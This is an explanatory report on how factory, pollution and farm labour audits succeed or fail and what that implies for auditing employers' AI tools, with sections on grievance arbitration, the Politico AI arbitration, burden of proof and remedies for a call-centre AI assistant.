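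TÜV Rheinland may well have done everything it was hired to do, but a buyer who heard that a factory had passed its audit might not have realised that nobody had checked the pillars. Similarly, an auditor hired to test the call centre's AI assistant for bias could give it an excellent report while supervisors were using it to build cases against agents.

### What auditors report and what they miss

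Measuring how often audits fail takes a larger sample than two disasters. Sarosh Kuruvilla's team at Cornell University spent two years persuading companies to share their data and obtained 40,458 audits from 13 countries. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that about 45% of them were unreliable. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, more than half relied on falsified or unreliable information. The share in the other 11 countries therefore can't have been much above a quarter.

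The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as one would expect if factories were forging their records. Kuruvilla's book on the subject describes consultants in China who coach factories to pass audits (reviewed in Riles 2021, *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*).

Audits can also miss abuses that leave no records to forge. Human Rights Watch cites a comparison by the auditing firm ELEVATE of its audits with its own surveys of workers. In India, 28% of the workers surveyed reported sexual harassment, but only 0.8% of audits detected inhumane treatment of any kind, including harassment. The gap is even larger than it looks, because each audit covers a whole factory and each survey response covers one worker. Even if the survey overstated the problem tenfold, a typical factory with 200 workers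 would have five or six victims, and nearly every audit should have found something.

The choice of auditor also affects the result. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

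| Difference between audits | Effect on recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all women, not all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, not all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | About one more violation |
| The visit is unannounced | No clear difference |

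Most factory workers are women, and auditors told the researchers that these workers speak more openly to other women. The result for unannounced visits is surprising, given the story about the fire extinguishers. Perhaps arriving unannounced prevents factories from hastily hanging extinguishers but doesn't help against a second set of books that is ready all year.

These effects are fairly small. When the factory paid for the audit, the average number of violations reported fell only from 6.5 to 5.9. But the study compared auditors' reports with each other, not with actual factory conditions, so it can't show how many violations every auditor missed.

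It also matters whom the auditor works for. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that a global clothing brand's own auditors did better audits, recording more violations. These auditors presumably had no need to please the factories, though they were not independent of the brand.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when pollution auditors no longer depend on the factories they audit. Many highly polluting plants there must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, for about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

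Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
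- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that were under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but the repeated readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to look compliant but not suspiciously good.

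Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance under the old rules, compared with about 5% under the new ones. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their average readings fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so plants slightly above the limit had little reason to cut pollution. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. Without a regulator willing to impose such penalties, honest reports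 might have done little to reduce pollution.

The plants got the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself. But the rules probably also depend on each other. An auditor hired by the plant can still win business through a reputation for leniency, even if some readings are repeated, and a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings.

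### The Bangladesh Accord

Even after an honest audit, somebody has to pay for the repairs. After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 brands eventually joined. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and the International Labour Organization provided the chair.

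The Accord differed from ordinary audits at almost every step. The brands paid into a common budget according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, and the Accord used the money to hire engineers as inspectors. Neither factories nor individual brands could choose the inspectors. The Accord published its findings for each factory, with a list of repairs and deadlines. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. They also had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

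The Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some 2 million workers. By its own count, the factories had fixed around 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections by 2019, though many had missed their deadlines. Unlike the Gujarat study, the Accord had no comparison group, but a fire door is easy to check and anyone could read the reports. Unions brought two arbitration cases against brands, and both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million.

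The Accord still missed hazards outside its remit, such as boilers, which its inspections didn't cover until one exploded at the Multifabs factory. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* describes the pilot programme that followed. It also criticises a TÜV Rheinland audit of the factory that didn't mention the Accord's findings, even though they were public.

Factory owners objected that foreign brands demanded expensive repairs while still pressing for low prices. Bangladesh's government wanted control of the inspections, and in 2020 a new body that also gave seats to factory owners took over. The Accord covered only factories that supplied its members, and it dealt with safety, not wages.

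### The Fair Food Program

The Fair Food Program in Florida's tomato fields relies much more on complaints. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, developed it, and large growers joined from 2010. Buyers such as Walmart and McDonald's sign contracts to pay extra for tomatoes, usually about a penny a pound, which the farms pass on to the workers. The buyers also promise to stop buying from any farm that the programme suspends.

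Workers learn the rules from other workers on paid time. They can call a hotline at any hour, so they can report a supervisor's harassment without waiting for the next audit. A separate council investigates the complaints and audits the farms, aiming to interview at least half the workers on each one.

The programme reports that it has resolved thousands of complaints and that buyers have paid tens of millions of dollars in premiums. The large number of complaints could mean either that abuse is common or that workers trust the hotline. Suspension is a strong penalty because a suspended farm has to find another buyer before its tomatoes rot.

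This strength also makes the scheme hard to copy. A few large companies buy much of Florida's crop, so a few contracts can cover most of the market. Covering a product with thousands of small buyers would be harder. Large companies can also refuse to take part, as the fast-food chain Wendy's did for years. Interviewing half the workforce is also expensive, though less so than if the farms were scattered over 66 countries.

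### Who chooses the AI auditor

New York City's law on hiring tools already requires an independent auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. The mostly good results in the published audits are therefore weak evidence, because Gujarat's auditors also reported good results that repeat measurements later contradicted.

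Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit that includes their content recommendation systems. The law forbids fees that depend on the result. But a platform may keep the same auditing firm for ten years, and Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had audited before.

Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025) warns that new supply chain laws could entrench factory audits further. AI audits carry the same risk. Once a law accepts a certificate as proof of good conduct, companies have a reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

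AI audits have one big advantage over the pollution audits in Gujarat, because a log entry doesn't change and two reviewers can read exactly the same one. Pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor and a second inspector can get different readings even when both are honest. Attestation can also prove that an auditor's test ran as agreed, though not that the auditor chose sensible questions.

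But some misuse of AI leaves nothing in the log for a second reviewer to find, which makes it more like harassment than smoke from a boiler. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat's experiment began with 42 auditing firms, but a union looking for someone who understands both call centres and language models may find only two or three people. Those people may also want work from the vendor.

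Under OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, the researchers who check for breaches work for the vendor, which makes them more like the clothing brand's own auditors. Palmarozzo's result is mildly encouraging for this arrangement. But the researchers need security clearances from the government they are checking, whereas the brand's auditors could keep their jobs without a factory's permission.

### An auditor for the call centre

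The call centre's agreement already provides for an expert whom both sides accept, at the employer's expense. The evidence from factories suggests being more specific:

| Question | Common factory practice | Term for the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The brand or the factory | A random draw from five experts whom both sides accept, with a new draw each year |
| Who pays? | Often the factory | The employer pays a flat fee to the outside accountant, who pays the expert whatever the report says |
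| What does the audit cover? | The brand's checklist | Both limits, any contractors, and a list of everything the expert did not examine |
| Who picks the sample? | The auditor, within what management shows | A random draw of log entries, supervisors and dates |
| Who re-checks? | Usually nobody | A second expert repeats a fifth of the work |
| What do people get to see? | Nothing, or a certificate | A summary of breaches, repairs and refusals of access, without customers' data or agents' names |

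Re-checking a fifth of the work would raise the expert's yearly cost from $8,000 to $9,600, or $24 per agent.

Re-checking alone won't reliably expose a lazy expert. Suppose an expert is assigned 300 of the supervisors' log entries, 2% of which have a false purpose, and approves them all unread. A second expert then checks 60 of those entries, with a 50% chance of recognising each false one. The chance of recognising at least one is only about 45%.

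The accountant could improve on this by planting false entries. Someone with a supervisor's account would ask for the mistakes of fictional agents and enter the purpose as "training", and the accountant would add ten of these requests to the 300. An expert who reads carefully and recognises half of all false entries has less than one chance in a thousand of missing all ten, so an expert who finds none has almost certainly not done the work. The accountant could also pay a small bonus for each planted entry found, which would reward accuracy without favouring a good or a bad report. Factory inspectors can hardly be tested this way, because planting a violation such as a locked fire exit would put workers in danger.

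To check the limit on replacement, the second expert could interview 12 of the 60 specialists in private and ask what they did the previous day. If several say they spent all day approving the assistant's answers, the expert will need to examine the payroll figures more closely.

The union should also copy Florida's paid training and its hotline. Many union members don't know what their contracts say about technology, and the colleague at the next desk may be the only person who sees a supervisor's breach. Members could complain directly to the expert, who would not tell the employer who had complained.

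Florida's market penalty is less suitable. If the call centre handles calls for a bank, the union could ask the bank to take its business elsewhere after a serious breach, but then the union's members would lose their jobs. A better agreement would require the employer to switch off the assistant's access to transcripts until the expert confirms that the breach has ended. That would cost the employer money every day, and the agents could keep answering the phones.

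## Disputes, proof and remedies

If the call centre's expert reports a breach, the employer may deny it. Under most American union agreements, the dispute then goes to *grievance arbitration*. The union files a written complaint (the grievance), and managers and union officials try to settle it. If they fail, a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.

### From a warning letter to a ruling

Suppose agent 217 gets a warning letter on 20 March that lists errors in 50 calls. The case might go like this:

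| Step | At the call centre | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The agent shows the letter to a union official | A few days |
| Information request | The union asks for the log entries about the 50 calls and asks the employer to stop deleting them | Ten days under the agreement |
| Grievance | Both sides meet and fail to agree | 113 days until they request a list of arbitrators |
| Choice of arbitrator | Each side strikes names from the list | 56 days |
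| Hearing | The supervisor and the agent testify | 155 days after the choice |
| Ruling | The arbitrator decides whether there was a breach | 90 days after the hearing |
| Remedy | The employer withdraws the letter and disables the feature | Days or months |
| Check | The expert asks the assistant for an agent's errors again | Repeated for a year |

The times for the middle four steps are American averages for the 2025 fiscal year, from the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service's *Time between Milestones* (2025). On average, getting a ruling took 320 days from the request to the agency for a list of arbitrators. The 113 days before the request bring the total to more than 14 months. (The separate steps add up to slightly less, probably because the agency doesn't have every date for every case.) But 41% of the labour cases the American Arbitration Association closed in 2025 settled before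 a ruling, according to its *Labor Grievance Arbitration and Mediation*.

AI tools can change a lot in 14 months. Flock changed what officers had to enter, or what cities could see, three times in the second half of 2025. If the call centre's vendor updates the assistant every month, the arbitrator will rule on a version that the employer replaced more than a year earlier. The union should therefore ask for a ruling that bars the employer from using any software to list agents' errors, rather than one that covers only version 4.1.

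The evidence may also be deleted before the hearing. If the employer keeps each log entry for 90 days, it will delete the 12 March entry in June, about eight months too early, unless the grievance stops the deletion.

In the meantime, agents who think the employer has broken the agreement must keep working and challenge the employer afterwards, unless the work endangers them or the employer is acting illegally. Thompson Rivers University's *Grievance Arbitration Process*, a chapter of a Canadian textbook, calls this rule "work now, grieve later". A supervisor could go on scoring agents for the whole 14 months, so the union would want an arbitrator who can order a temporary halt to the scoring within a couple of weeks.

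Faster procedures exist. Webb and Wagar (2018), in *Expedited Arbitration*, compared Canadian dismissal cases and found that expedited cases did not have significantly different outcomes from the rest. This is encouraging, but an arbitrator may need more time to understand a usage log than a dismissal. The American Arbitration Association also has an AI tool that drafts rulings for a human arbitrator to review. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association says the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, and expects to extend it to employment law eventually. But in an average labour case only 90 of the 433 days come after the hearing, so an earlier hearing date would help more than faster drafting.

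### Politico's two AI tools

One of the first American arbitrations over AI limits involved the news company Politico. Its union contract, which the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024) has published, took effect in February 2024. Politico had to give the union 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would "materially and substantively impact" its members' job duties, and to bargain over the effects if asked. If the two sides hadn't agreed by the end of the 60 days, Politico could go ahead anyway. A separate clause required AI that assists in "newsgathering" to follow Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

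Politico's home page carried AI-written Live Summaries of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and of the vice-presidential debate that October. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) sets out the union's complaints. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's own stylebook bars, and somebody removed errors without the usual correction. In March 2025 Politico launched the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. It described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law. It also made up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

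The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. These can only have been about the convention summaries, since the other uses came later. The contract set deadlines for the early steps but not for the hearing or the ruling. For a grievance in the union's own name, the early steps could take at most 14 weeks under those deadlines. The hearing took place on 11 July 2025.

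Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified for management. Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* that Schatz conceded a sample of Report-Builder's output did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to the tool. He said it was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output. Schatz also said he wouldn't publish a report as an article "because it's not an article". MediaPost's *AI Fail* said that sounded right.

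Management had a textual argument, because the oversight clause covers newsgathering and a tool that repackages finished articles arguably gathers no news. Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* dismisses this as tap dancing around the word. Management's argument from the lack of human review was weaker, because a duty of human oversight would be meaningless if an employer could escape it by not having humans oversee the tool.

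The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that he found violations of the notice, bargaining and oversight terms for both tools. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. This account comes from the winning side, but Politico's leaders didn't contest it. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints their statement, which said that they respected the decision and that "we must adapt quickly".

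The two sides then spent months negotiating the remedy. In May 2026 the union announced that Politico would shut down Report-Builder and not revive Live Summaries. Axios reports that the company had dismantled the tools by July, almost two years after the four-day convention.

The oversight clause probably mattered more to this result than the notice clause. If Politico had only failed to give notice, it could have given notice after the ruling, bargained for 60 days and relaunched both tools. But a tool that nobody reviews would still break the oversight clause after those 60 days.

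### If the tool had been hidden

Politico's journalists discovered the AI tools without a usage log because the errors appeared on the company's website or in reports sent to subscribers. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* quotes a Northwest Labor Press account of a similar case at the newspaper group McClatchy. A reporter in Tacoma saw a colleague's story republished in choppy prose without his byline, and the staff eventually traced it to an AI rewriting tool. The lack of notice at Politico was also easy to prove, because the company could have produced any notice it had sent.

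Suppose Politico had instead bought software that secretly ranked its reporters by the quality of their drafts. Readers would not have seen the rankings, and a low-ranked reporter would have noticed, at most, a small pay rise. Even if someone had leaked the rankings, the union might have lost. Ranking reporters doesn't obviously change their job duties, so the company could have argued that it didn't have to give notice. The contract forbids using security surveillance to evaluate performance, but it lets Politico inspect work files and emails.

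The deadlines could also have caused trouble. The union has 15 business days to file a grievance in its own name, counted from when it "knew or should have known" of the event. An employer could claim that an obscure line in a software update should have alerted the union months earlier. For hidden tools, the filing period should start when the union receives evidence of the breach. The right to arbitrate should also outlast the contract. At Politico, it ends with the contract's term on 31 January 2027.

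### Who has to prove what

Arbitrators usually decide which version of events is more likely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the *burden of proof* loses. A union that alleges a breach normally has the burden, but an employer that disciplines someone normally has to prove that it had good reason.

Fortune (2026) reports that The Washington Post fired its columnist Karen Attiah in September 2025 for "gross misconduct" over social media posts about the death of the activist Charlie Kirk. In August 2026 an arbitrator ordered the Post to reinstate her with back pay. The burden of proof was on the Post, not Attiah. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the arbitrator wrote that the paper had "failed to establish" gross misconduct.

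Agent 217 can use the same rule by challenging the warning itself. The employer then has to prove the 50 errors, and its best evidence is the transcripts, which the agreement forbids it to rely on in a disciplinary notice. Using them would help the union prove a breach, and leaving them out would weaken the employer's defence of the warning. This works only when scoring leads to discipline, because an agent who missed a promotion over a secret score has no warning to challenge.

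If the union directly alleges a breach of the limit, the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. Supervisor 14 marked the 12 March request about the agent's 50 transcripts as "training", but the training calendar shows no session that month.

If the union has to prove the breach and has the log entry, it will probably win. Without the entry, it has only the letter as evidence and will probably lose, because the supervisor can say that the errors come from notes made while listening to live calls.

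If the employer has to prove compliance, it must show that somebody used the 50 transcripts for training, which will be difficult if the calendar shows no training. If the log is missing because a server failed, the employer loses even if the supervisor took notes. Any agent could also claim to have been scored in secret, and no employer could disprove it. This burden is therefore reasonable only for facts the employer can document, such as which records a manager consulted before writing a warning, and for exceptions the employer claims. For example, if the union shows that the payroll lists 51 specialists instead of 60, the employer should have to prove that demand fell enough to lower the minimum.

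Under a third rule, the union has the burden of proof, but if the employer can't produce a record it promised to keep, the arbitrator presumes that the record would have supported the union. The employer can rebut this presumption with an innocent explanation for the missing record. If the employer produces the log entry, the case goes as it did under the first rule; otherwise, the union wins unless the employer can show, for example, that the vendor recorded an outage on 12 March.

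American wage law has had a similar rule since 1946, when the Supreme Court decided *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery*. If an employer did not keep proper records of working time, employees can prove their unpaid hours with a reasonable estimate, which the employer then has to rebut. Federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic evidence in general. They may presume that it was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to keep it from the other side. A union would find that intent hard to prove, because the employer usually holds the evidence of it too.

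How much a missing log should count against the employer depends on how often logs go missing innocently. Suppose the arbitrator initially puts the chance of a breach at 10%, and a guilty employer would delete the log half the time. If honest faults wipe out the log on 2% of days, a missing log raises the chance of a breach to about 74%. At 20% of days, it raises the chance to only about 22%. A presumption against the employer is much fairer when the logging normally works. The agreement should require the employer to report faults when they happen, rather than first raising them at the hearing.

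Losing a log must also have consequences as serious as those of the breach it could hide. If an employer owes $500 for a forbidden list but only $50 for a missing log entry, it can save $450 by deleting the entry that records the list.

### What each remedy can repair

| Remedy | What it does for the agents | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the tool down | Stops further scoring with it | Past warnings stay on file, and agents lose the tool's useful features |
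| Deleting the data | Prevents reuse of the scores | Copies may survive, and other agents may lose evidence |
| Reinstatement and back pay | Restores a dismissed agent's job and income | The supervisor can still use the tool on others |
| Fixed damages | Compensates agents who can't prove a loss | A rich employer may treat them as a fee |
| Suspension | Costs the employer money until it fixes the problem | Honest users lose access too |
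| Termination | Ends the employer's access to the system or the deal | The limits usually end with it |

Deletion needs the most care, because the scores may be the only proof other agents have. The outside accountant could keep a sealed copy until those agents' grievances are over. To check a shutdown, the expert can repeat the live test, and the accountant can ask the vendor whether the employer still pays for the feature. At Politico, anyone can see whether the Live Summaries come back, but the union would need a subscriber's account to check Report-Builder.

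Reinstatement doesn't help with the nine empty specialist posts, because nobody lost a job. The arbitrator could order the employer to fill them, but if that is the only remedy, the employer keeps the wages it saved while they were empty. If a specialist costs $50,000 a year, leaving nine posts empty saves $450,000 a year. The agreement could require the employer to pay the savings into a training fund or divide them among the remaining specialists, who did some of the extra work.

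Fixed damages are useful because an agent's loss from a secret score is hard to measure. The parties agree on a sum in advance, and the arbitrator only has to count the breaches. American courts generally won't enforce a sum meant to punish rather than to estimate the loss, so the union should record how the parties arrived at it. Even small sums add up quickly, since 20 forbidden lists a day at $500 each would cost the employer $300,000 in a 30-day month.

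Termination is the most drastic remedy, and often the least believable threat. If the union ended its agreement over one supervisor's misconduct, its members would lose their pay scales and the limits on AI. A vendor that earns $10 million a year from a customer will probably tolerate a breach that costs it $1 million in reputation, and the customer knows this. Dozens of cities could drop their licence plate cameras because they can police without them. Less drastic remedies are easier to carry out. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli ministry's subscriptions and left the rest active, and unions took two brands to arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord without ending the Accord.

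### Retaliation against people who complain

None of these remedies will help if agents are afraid to report a breach. American labour law forbids private employers to punish employees for filing a grievance, but enforcing that takes time too. Attiah waited almost a year for reinstatement. A call-centre agent on $800 a week would lose about $40,000 in wages over the same period, and would recover it only by winning the case. An agent who reports a breach that affected a colleague takes this risk for no personal gain.

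The union can take on some of the risk by filing the grievance in its own name, as Politico's contract allows. But if only one agent got a letter about 50 calls, the supervisor will still know who complained.

Dismissal is also the easiest form of retaliation to notice. A supervisor can instead give the agent worse shifts or search more of the agent's calls for errors. The log can help reveal the extra searching. If supervisors opened two of the agent's transcripts in the 60 days before the complaint and 40 in the 60 days after, the employer should be able to explain the increase. The reason may be innocent, since somebody has to read transcripts to investigate the complaint.

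The agreement could shift the burden of proof here as well. If the employer disciplines an agent within six months of a complaint, it would have to prove it would have done the same without the complaint. Employers may fear that agents who expect a warning will rush to complain first. An employer can counter this with records of poor work that predate the complaint.

A party to the agreement can face retaliation too. Anthropic asked a contractor how the Pentagon had used the company's model, and that question became one of the Pentagon's reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk.

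### The employers' case against heavy remedies

Employers have good reasons to resist severe penalties. A supervisor who asks for "coaching points" may not realise that the answer is a forbidden list of errors. The parties may also disagree about what a term covers, as they did about "newsgathering" at Politico, and an employer that misreads an unclear term hasn't necessarily acted in bad faith. Heavy penalties could also make managers afraid to introduce tools that agents would like.

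Some employers object that AI changes too fast for guarantees in a contract, as the investigative newsroom ProPublica told Columbia Journalism Review. That is a better argument against permanent bans than against penalties for breaking a promise the employer has already made. The union at Politico didn't object to every AI tool. Its chair, Ariel Wittenberg, said "We're not anti-AI" on the day of the arbitration hearing, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*.

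Severe penalties can make breaches harder to detect, because they give the employer a reason to record less. An arbitrator whose only remedy is to shut the system down may also hesitate to rule that a breach occurred.

Graded penalties deal with much of this. The employer could get a short *cure period* to fix a breach before any penalty applies. This works well for a wrong setting, which the employer can change in an afternoon, but poorly for a dismissal that has already cost someone a year's income. An employer could also score agents for six months, switch the feature off within ten days of being caught, and keep the benefit of the scoring without penalty. Fixing a breach in time should therefore spare the employer the penalty but not the duty to pay compensation, and repeat breaches should not get a cure period.

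An employer unsure about a term could also ask the arbitrator for a quick ruling before switching a feature on. This would delay a useful tool by weeks but reduce the risk of having to withdraw it after a year.

The call centre's agreement could combine these terms:

> If the employer reports a breach and ends it within ten days, it will compensate the affected agents but pay no penalty. Otherwise it will also pay $500 for each forbidden score or list, up to $50,000 a month. If it cannot produce a month's log, it will pay the full $50,000 unless it proves an innocent cause. After a second breach within a year, it will switch off the assistant's access to transcripts until the expert confirms that the breach has ended. An arbitrator will decide within 14 days on any request for a temporary halt.

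The monthly limit protects the employer from a ruinous bill, but it also makes every list after the hundredth free. An employer that makes 600 lists a month would pay an average of about $83 per list. If it thinks each list is worth more than that, only losing access to the transcripts is likely to stop it.
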